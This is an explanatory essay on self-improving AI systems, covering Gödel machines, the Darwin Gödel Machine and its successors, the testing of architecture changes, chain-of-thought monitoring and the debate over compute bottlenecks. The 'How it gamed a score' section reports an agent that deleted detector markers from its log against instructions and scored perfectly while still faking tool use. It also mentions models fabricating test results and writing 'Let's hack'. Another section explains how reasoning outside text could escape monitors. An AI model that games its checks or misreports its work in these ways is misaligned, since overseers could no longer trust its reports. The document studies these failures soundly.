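Step 2 makes the method less short-sighted than a loop that keeps any change that raises the score. "Carrying on" includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so the machine accepts a rewrite only if switching now beats the expected result of waiting. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal in this sense, though it need not be the best program that exists.

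Some improvements would be easy to prove, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. Other changes are improvements but cannot be proved to be. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and the machine has to ignore improvements that depend on them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that proving a change useful would not let the machine solve problems that no program with its resources could solve.

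The search time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher divides its time among the short programs, giving longer ones a smaller share. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 40 instructions gets a share of 10<sup>−40</sup>. Finding its proof could then take around 10<sup>40</sup> times as long as running that program alone. Even if the program needs just one operation, that is over 300 trillion years on a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but such results ignore constant factors, however large.

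### Why a proof about a trained network needs a trial

Before a Gödel machine replaces its own neural network with one of a different architecture, it has to prove that the new network will earn more reward after training. Training is a computation, so the final weights follow from the data, the seed and the axioms about the hardware. But nobody knows a general way to derive them that is much shorter than doing the training. Schmidhuber allows for such cases by letting the machine run a computation and record the result as a theorem, so the proof would contain a complete training run.

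The proof would also have to cover data the network hasn't seen. For a language model, the axioms would have to describe what people will write and ask, and which answers are good, and nobody has a formal specification of either. The machine could instead assume that future tasks resemble its test tasks, and prove from test results that the new network is probably better. Schmidhuber's system permits such an axiom, but the conclusion then depends on an ordinary experiment and on the assumption being right.

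Even changes to the code around a network are hard to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of giving a programming agent a testing tool. A tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it seems bound to help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with benchmark tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model tools, instructions and a procedure to follow. The agent edits its scaffold while the model stays fixed.

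1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140 on the main benchmark.
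5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The score affects which agents become parents. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and the chance of being picked is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50 percent and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 40 percent but has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is more likely to develop the weaker one. The ancestors of the best agent in the main run included two that scored below their own parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

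After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench, % | Polyglot, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
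| Original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the original agent made every change, the system still achieved about 60 percent of the full gain. So at most about 40 percent of the gain came from agents getting better at improving agents, and that estimate is rough because the table compares single runs. The full system's gains on Polyglot seem repeatable, since three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

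The Polyglot scores in the table come from the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 percent of tasks and the starting agent 14.2 percent, so the gain fell from 24 points to 16.5. Some drop is expected, because the search selected the agent for its high score on those 50 tasks. On SWE-bench, the best agent scored about the same as a leading human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51 percent of the same 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone.

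The changes were sensible engineering. They let the agent view part of a file and replace one passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They also had it make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best. The changes helped when the agent ran on other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The evidence of transfer was weaker for the agent evolved on Polyglot, which gained 1.3 and 1.2 points with two other models, or about three of 225 tasks each.

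One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

### How it gamed a score

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the output. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when none had been run.

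The researchers' code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using real tools. One agent reached 1.67 through honest attempts at a solution, such as deleting made-up tool output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions. It still made false reports of tool use, but the detector could no longer find them.

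The agents could not see the detector's code during this run. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when agents could see the code. In the main experiments, the model that suggested improvements did see the benchmark's private tests, but the researchers checked the logs and found no sign that any agent had stored the answers.

### Successors

An agent that scores well may still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced in 2025, therefore chooses which agent to develop by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 20 of 60, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants 35 of 60. A has the better individual score, but the system is more likely to develop B, because B's family has solved 40 of 70 tasks and A's only 26. According to *Hierarchical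 Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that knowing the true long-term value of each agent's family would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. In practice, the system still needs trials, because it has to estimate that value by creating and testing descendants.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing but gave the agent more evidence for each change. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. This one can also show it two tasks that the same agent attempted, or two agents' attempts at the same task. For example, if a failed task depends on ten features of the code and one is faulty, a random guess finds the fault one time in ten. If another failed task has the same fault and shares only two of those features, the chance rises to one in two. With a fixed open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,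 the Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The same code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9 percent. Better code around the model can therefore make a very large difference, at least on a benchmark of this kind.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that suggested its improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that can. The change brought no clear benefit on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, where the new system's median score on the full set of tasks was 26.7 percent over five runs. The new system did better than the original on tasks other than coding, which the original mostly failed unless people adapted it by hand.

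One experiment in *Hyperagents* tested whether a system could carry a better improvement procedure over to a new subject. The researchers developed procedures on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to build an agent that grades answers to mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, agents built with the transferred procedures had a median accuracy of 63 percent, compared with 0 for those built with the original procedure. The zero was partly due to answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning how to submit a grade. When the procedure could keep changing for 200 rounds, accuracy reached 64 percent starting from the transferred version and 61 percent starting from scratch, not a significant difference. The transferred procedures gave the system a head start but no clear long-term advantage. Zhang and colleagues say that their results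 do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). But all these systems improve the code around a language model whose weights and architecture stay the same.

### Code, weights and architecture

A change to the code around the model takes effect immediately, and an agent can undo it by restoring a file. Changing the weights requires training, but that training can start from the current weights and may need far less data than the original training. A new architecture usually means training a successor from scratch. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves retraining the model to future work because it takes so much computing. Allen-Zhu spent $100,000 on one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, enough to score about 285 coding agents at $350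 each.

A successor can sometimes inherit weights from the old network. This is easy when an added part has no effect at first. For example, if all the weights in a new Canon layer, which mixes neighbouring tokens, start at zero, the enlarged network gives exactly the same outputs as the old one, and training can continue from there. A feed-forward part can also be widened without changing its output. If one of its units passes on its value multiplied by 0.8, two copies that each multiply by 0.4 can replace it with the same combined effect. A small random difference between the copies lets training develop them separately.

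Replacing a part is harder. Replacing a standard feed-forward part with one of Shazeer's gated ones adds a factor xV. To keep the outputs the same, xV would have to equal 1 for every input x, and no table V can do that. Using 1 + xV and starting with V at zero solves the problem. Replacing ordinary attention with linear attention has no such solution. A programmer can copy the tables that produce each token's label and content, but linear attention's fixed-size memory cannot hold the full record, so the outputs change and the network needs more training to recover.

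Inherited weights also make a comparison less fair, because they suit the old design. A network that has already learned to copy neighbouring words through attention may gain little from a Canon layer added later, even if the layer would have helped from the start. Continuing from old weights is another estimate that saves compute but probably favours designs close to the current one.

### How many accepted changes are real improvements

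Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to itself and 5 percent of them help. Its test passes half of the helpful changes and 5 percent of the others. The system accepts 25 of the 50 helpful changes and about 47 of the 950 others, so only 34 percent of the accepted changes help. If each of the other accepted changes does half as much harm as a helpful change does good, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

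Retesting helps a great deal if the errors are random. The system can repeat the test with new tasks or new seeds and keep only the changes that pass every time. The last column of the table shows what happens if 10 of the 950 unhelpful changes always pass because of a flaw in the test.

| Tests passed | Helpful changes left | Share that are real, random errors only | Share that are real, with 10 exploits |
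|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 34% | 30% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 6.25 | 98% | 38% |

A second test removes most of the false improvements caused by random errors, but it also rejects half of the remaining real ones. If the pool contains exploits, a third test makes matters worse, because it removes more real improvements and leaves the exploits, which only a different kind of test would catch.

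A longer second test rejects fewer good changes. If all helpful changes help equally, making the test 2.3 times as long raises the share of them that pass from 50 to 80 percent, while the false alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Running it only on the 72 or so changes that passed the first test adds about 17 percent to total testing. This leaves 20 helpful changes, which make up 89 percent of the changes that pass both tests if the errors are random.

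The staged tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine follow a similar plan, but the final score on 200 tasks includes the 60 tasks used to select the agent, so some of its early luck remains in the result. The archive limits the harm from a bad change because the system can always go back to an earlier agent. A Gödel machine would accept no false improvements as long as its axioms were true, but it would miss nearly all of the 50 real improvements.

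### What the score leaves out

The agent that removed the markers got a perfect score for not making false reports while still making them. A successor can also match its predecessor on every test and differ in something nobody measured. Proof would not prevent this, because a Gödel machine compares only utilities. If its utility formula leaves out honesty, a rewrite that makes it less honest can still be provably better by that formula.

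For a new architecture, one such property is how much of the model's reasoning people can read. Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a Transformer has to do this on hard problems. Within the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The last layer's result can get back to the first only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Reasoning that takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the text.

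When a model writes out its reasoning, people or another program can check it for signs of bad intentions. Models that cheat on a task have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. The method is far from complete, since a model may leave out part of its reasoning or learn to disguise it, and some harmful actions need little reasoning.

Some newer architectures feed lists of numbers back into the network instead of words, so they can reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might lose the safety advantage entirely. An automated search that scores only loss or accuracy would not penalize them for this. The looped Transformer that agents found in Chen and colleagues' experiments passes through its one layer only eight times, so it can perform no more steps in sequence than eight ordinary layers can. With hundreds of passes,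 the same design could do much more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Developers could test for this before they accept a successor. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring how well a model solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning, whether altering its written reasoning changes its answer, and how often a monitor catches deliberate misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive scores that another language model can assign. Legibility measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

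If developers added these measures to the score that drives the search, the search might select models whose reasoning only looks readable. It would be safer to apply the measures only to the few finalists. But if developers kept rejecting finalists on these grounds and rerunning the search, the measures would gradually become part of the selection anyway.

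## How far better judgement could replace experiments

Human researchers usually rely on judgement when they choose what to work on, because they have neither the proof that a Gödel machine requires nor the trial results that its successors use. Researchers disagree about how many trials a designer with much better judgement could skip.

### What good judgement saves

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would be a real improvement at full scale. Someone who picks at random has to train about 1,000 candidates, on average, to find one. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in ten, they need only about ten runs. At $100,000 per run, the price of Allen-Zhu's largest models, this cuts the cost of the search from $100 million to $1 million, with the same search space and the same test.

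Most of the reduction in testing comes from the first improvements in the success rate. Raising the rate further, from one in ten to nine in ten, avoids only about nine more runs, so a designer could skip most of the testing without near-perfect foresight. But it would need information that separates the good candidates from the rest. A superintelligence would have to start from the same published record as human researchers, which consists mostly of small-scale results.

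A more capable designer could also learn more from each run. Most automated searches reduce a run to a single score, although the run also shows which tokens the model predicts badly, how that changes during training, and what each part of the network computes. One agent in the team that produced Context-First DeltaNet used a failed experiment to work out that two corrections were in the wrong order. A designer who could do that every time would learn nearly as much from failures as from successes. But an unlucky random seed affects the details of a run as well as its final score, so studying one run more closely can't fully separate the effects of the design from those of the seed.

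Better judgement would replace the most experiments if a theory could predict the result of training, much as engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. Partial theories exist. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to adjust a network's settings so that the best learning rate barely changes as the network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion. Their theory doesn't predict which of two unfamiliar designs will end up with the lower loss. A theory that did would also have to describe the training text, because the loss depends on patterns in the text that nobody has listed. People would need some large runs to check such a theory, but once confirmed it would apply to many designs without a separate training run for each.

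### What the brain proves

The human brain is the main evidence that much better designs than today's are possible. By common estimates, a child hears around 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 450,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since children also see, touch and ask questions, and evolution has shaped their brains. Even so, a system can almost certainly learn language, and much else, from far less text than current models use.

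In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain implies for AI safety, writes that he expects somebody to find a fairly simple learning method, closer to that of the human brain, which would far surpass language models while using much less compute. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI's abilities.) He also expects that once the method produces its first impressive results, reaching superintelligence will take little further research. If he is right, a designer using this method could skip the long series of ever larger training runs.

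The brain is weaker evidence about compute than about data. One common guess, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, is that it does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Inkling's training took roughly

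6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 10<sup>25</sup>

operations. On this guess, the brain's advantage is several hundred thousand times in text but only about ten times in arithmetic. If a brain-like candidate needed thirty years' worth of arithmetic to show its quality, testing it would cost about $2 million at the price Allen-Zhu paid. A very good learner might stand out long before then, but the brain doesn't guarantee that either.

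The brain also doesn't prove that such a design would suit today's chips. It stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, where the signal passes. A GPU has to fetch its weights from separate memory, and it reaches full speed only when it uses each fetched number many times, as when multiplying large matrices. A network with sparse, irregular connections might learn well from little data but run so slowly on a GPU that an ordinary Transformer would beat it for the same money.

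The effort needed to find the design is even less certain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Its instructions for the brain have to fit in that space along with those for the rest of the body, whereas Inkling's weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. This supports Byrnes's view that a very good learner can have a fairly simple plan. But a short plan can be hard to find, since even 100 characters allow about 10<sup>198</sup> texts. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, though it was not a search for good learners, and a deliberate designer could be much faster. After more than a century of work, neuroscientists only partly understand how the brain learns.

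### The case for an experimental bottleneck

Many researchers think that progress depends mainly on experiments, whatever the quality of the thinking. Their dispute with the other side is usually about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that if AI automates AI research, this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The sceptics' answer, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets it out before arguing against it, goes roughly like this:

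1. People learn what works in machine learning by running experiments, and experiments take compute.
2. Better thinkers waste fewer experiments, but only until there is no waste left.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments.
4. With a fixed amount of compute, progress therefore slows down again, however many thinkers there are and however clever they are.

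The second step assumes that every improvement needs a minimum amount of experimentation. A theory that could predict how networks train would lower that minimum, so the argument is strongest where no such theory exists, as with unfamiliar architectures.

Economists have a standard formula for such bottlenecks:

R = (a·L<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)·K<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>

R is the pace of research, L is the amount of research thinking and K is the compute for experiments, each measured as a multiple of its current level. The share a measures how much the pace currently depends on thinking, and r measures how easily thinking and compute can replace each other. With r = −1 and a = 0.5, the formula describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster removes nearly all of the thinking time but doesn't shorten the waiting time,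 so the project finishes at most twice as fast.

With a = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, the pace of research is:

| r | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

For any negative r, the term L<sup>r</sup> shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, which leaves a ceiling of (1 − a)<sup>1/r</sup>. For r = −0.25, the ceiling is 0.5<sup>−4</sup>, or 16. At r = 0 the formula becomes L<sup>a</sup>K<sup>1−a</sup>, which has no ceiling. The rows for −0.25 and 0.5 differ by less than a factor of two after a tenfold increase in thinking, but by a factor of over 17,000 after a millionfold increase. So it may be hard to predict how far automated research can go from its early effects.

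The ceiling also depends heavily on a. A lone researcher with a large company's processors would have plenty of compute but too little thinking, so a would be close to 1. With a = 0.9 and r = −0.25, the ceiling is 10,000 instead of 16. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, a should roughly equal the share they spend on thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3 and the same r, the ceiling falls to about 5.

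### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate r from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If thinking and compute can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher, whereas that ratio should hardly have changed if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

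Economists express the result as an elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − r). A value above 1 means that compute and thinking are substitutes, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either holds research back. Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on how they measure compute. Using the raw quantity, they found σ = 2.58, or r of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling. They then used the number of frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models get larger. This measure gave σ = −0.10. An elasticity of this kind can't be negative, but the estimate is close enough to zero that the difference could be due to chance. At σ = 0, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

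Whitfill and Wu's first result did not entirely hold up when they changed the data or the method, though they report that both results did. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which corresponds to r of about −0.12 and, with a = 0.5, to a ceiling of around 300. The second result stayed near zero or below it in nearly every version, but it may follow largely from an assumption. They had research compute data only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

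Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

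For architecture, the choice between the two definitions depends on whether results from small models hold at full scale. Raw compute is the right measure if a designer can learn what it needs from small models, because cheaper chips then buy more experiments. If a design's quality can be seen only near full scale, the number of frontier experiments matters more. Going by Gundlach and colleagues' results, raw compute is probably the better measure for modest changes and frontier experiments for radical ones.

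### Forethought's replies

Forethought, a research organisation, had already offered an answer to the argument about frontier experiments in a note published four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments near that size were possible. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

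This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, in which research needs thinking and frontier experiments in fixed proportions, but it doesn't show that frontier experiments are unimportant. The number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for part of the shortage. The growth of the training runs may also have produced some of the progress, because some algorithms only help in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100.

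Forethought also objects to borrowing r from other industries. Manufacturing studies put r at about −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about 6 if a = 0.5. But those studies measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who think faster or better, and they usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. These are only guesses from a small sample, but they concern the relevant improvement, which is in the quality of researchers.

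Forethought also argues that researchers can reorganise their work around whatever resource is abundant. Economists find that labour and capital replace each other more easily in the long run than in the short run, perhaps because firms invent new methods of production. A research group with an unlimited capacity to think might design smaller experiments, stop bad runs sooner and check every line of code. In the extreme case, enough AI thinkers could do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, so thinking can in principle replace compute.

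That last example also shows that the formula leaves out the compute AI thinking uses. Working through a training run in words would take far more compute than doing the run. Thinking and experiments already compete for the same processors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

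Forethought concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could, within a year, bring an improvement equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. These are careful guesses, as the researchers acknowledge. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that explicitly leaves out experiment compute.

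Forethought's argument also doesn't depend on better architectures. Forethought points out that AI might improve through better tools around the model or better data, and that only one route has to avoid the bottleneck. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if new architectures remained as hard to test as they are now.

### Which limits intelligence relaxes

A commenter on the forum LessWrong listed reasons why an imagined automated search would miss the best possible design. The search would start from a library of every published technique and score new combinations on small, quick tests. The table shows five of the commenter's reasons and what a more capable designer could do about each.

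| Limit | What intelligence could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The search tries a finite number of designs | The choice of designs and the lessons from each trial | The number of full-scale runs the chips allow |
| Small tests don't match full-scale results exactly | The choice of tests and the theory for interpreting them | Effects that appear only in large models |
| The search starts from known building blocks | The blocks themselves | Very little |
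| The hardware suits some designs better than others | The code, and in time the chips | The chips that exist today |
| The training data are noisy | The selection and cleaning of the data | Whatever is unpredictable in the text itself |

Greater intelligence helps most with the limits set by inherited building blocks, because a better thinker could propose designs outside the search space. Hardware limits take longer to overcome, because a new chip takes years to design and manufacture even when the idea is good. Noise in the data limits how accurate any architecture's predictions can be. If half of all writers would continue a sentence with one word and half with another, the best possible prediction is 50 percent for each.

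The commenter expected that a later version of the system, in which the AI designs its own successor using the results of all earlier runs, would no longer be limited by small tests or inherited blocks. That seems too optimistic about the tests. Two designs may perform alike at every size anyone has tried but differently in larger models. If the existing results contain no sign of that difference, thinking about them more carefully cannot reveal it. The designer would need a theory of why the designs should perform differently at larger sizes, and a large run to check it.

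The commenter also noted that the available hardware limits a network's size and that many uses need quick answers. These limits affect which designs are worth having, and a clever designer would account for them from the start.

### What two theorems imply

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) analyses computational limits on self-improving software. Two theorems that people often cite as limits on any designer, however intelligent, imply less than they seem to.

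David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem for search in 1997. It shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. For example, if three candidates can each be good or bad, there are eight possible cases. The first candidate is good in four of them, and the second is good in two of those four. Learning that the first is good therefore doesn't help predict whether the second is, and no order of testing is better than any other on average.

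The theorem applies when all eight cases are equally likely, which is not true of real architectures. Similar designs tend to get similar scores, and a change that helps one network often helps others, which is why search has beaten random choice. The theorem does imply that a designer's advantage has to come from knowing such regularities, so a designer with no information about how networks behave would do no better than guessing, however intelligent it was.

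Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as printing a number below 2. It shows that no method can correctly decide from the text of every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't rule out predicting a network's loss from its code, because it concerns methods that must work for all programs, including those that run forever. A training run with a fixed number of steps always ends, so anyone can find out its loss by running it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the loss can be predicted faster than by doing the run.

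The time hierarchy theorem comes closer. It implies that no single method can predict the output of every program in much less time than the program takes to run. But that includes programs written specifically to be hard to predict. An architecture designer needs only a rough estimate of the loss, and only for designs it has chosen itself. It can discard any design whose loss it doesn't know how to predict, at the risk of discarding some good ones. So there could still be a good shortcut for the networks people would want to build.

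### How good AI research judgement was in 2026

Theory leaves the question open, but we can look at how well current systems judge research. They do best when a result is quick to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test the company repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

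Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't apply to real training runs. The comparison between models still shows very fast progress. But Claude can time a new version of the code and try again at once, and a faster version that passes the checks is an improvement by definition. Someone who changes an architecture has to wait for a model to train, and then for a larger one to train.

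Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was good, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The results suggest that models are getting better at noticing wrong turns, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall.

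In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two people closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method then failed to carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the score was an imperfect guide to the full-scale result.

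Results are weaker where no quick score exists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

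The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the original researchers, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent half of its language-model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.

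This matters for architecture because the agents misjudged how much a small test can show. An agent that treats one weak negative result as final would have rejected Canon layers after the academic-scale experiment. More compute would not have helped these agents much, since they left much of their budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to one model. However, both models now have successors, and this kind of judgement could improve quickly. The AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts found, but the agents did not act on this criticism well.

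### Whether the gains feed back

Better judgement would matter much more if each improvement in AI sped up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be to keep accelerating progress without more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They estimate that making training 1 percent more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points, and that 1 percent more research effort makes training about 1 percent more efficient in the long run. For the feedback to sustain itself, a 0.065-point gain must therefore increase research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

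They put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI seemed to give engineers little or no benefit. In a 2026 survey, staff at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and sixteen successive increases of 9 percent would multiply productivity by about four. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold estimate is too high, so the true figure per point is probably below 9 percent. They also think that it has been rising.

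The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it assumes that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Another figure they list, ten times a year for the whole process of building a model, would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. A third, 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models, would raise it to about 18 percent. The calculation therefore can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

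Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, and give architecture as an example of work where it takes many. They show how this could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose two necessary parts of a process each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The process then needs 50.5 percent of the original compute, so it is not quite twice as efficient. Improving that part further gains almost nothing until the other part improves too.
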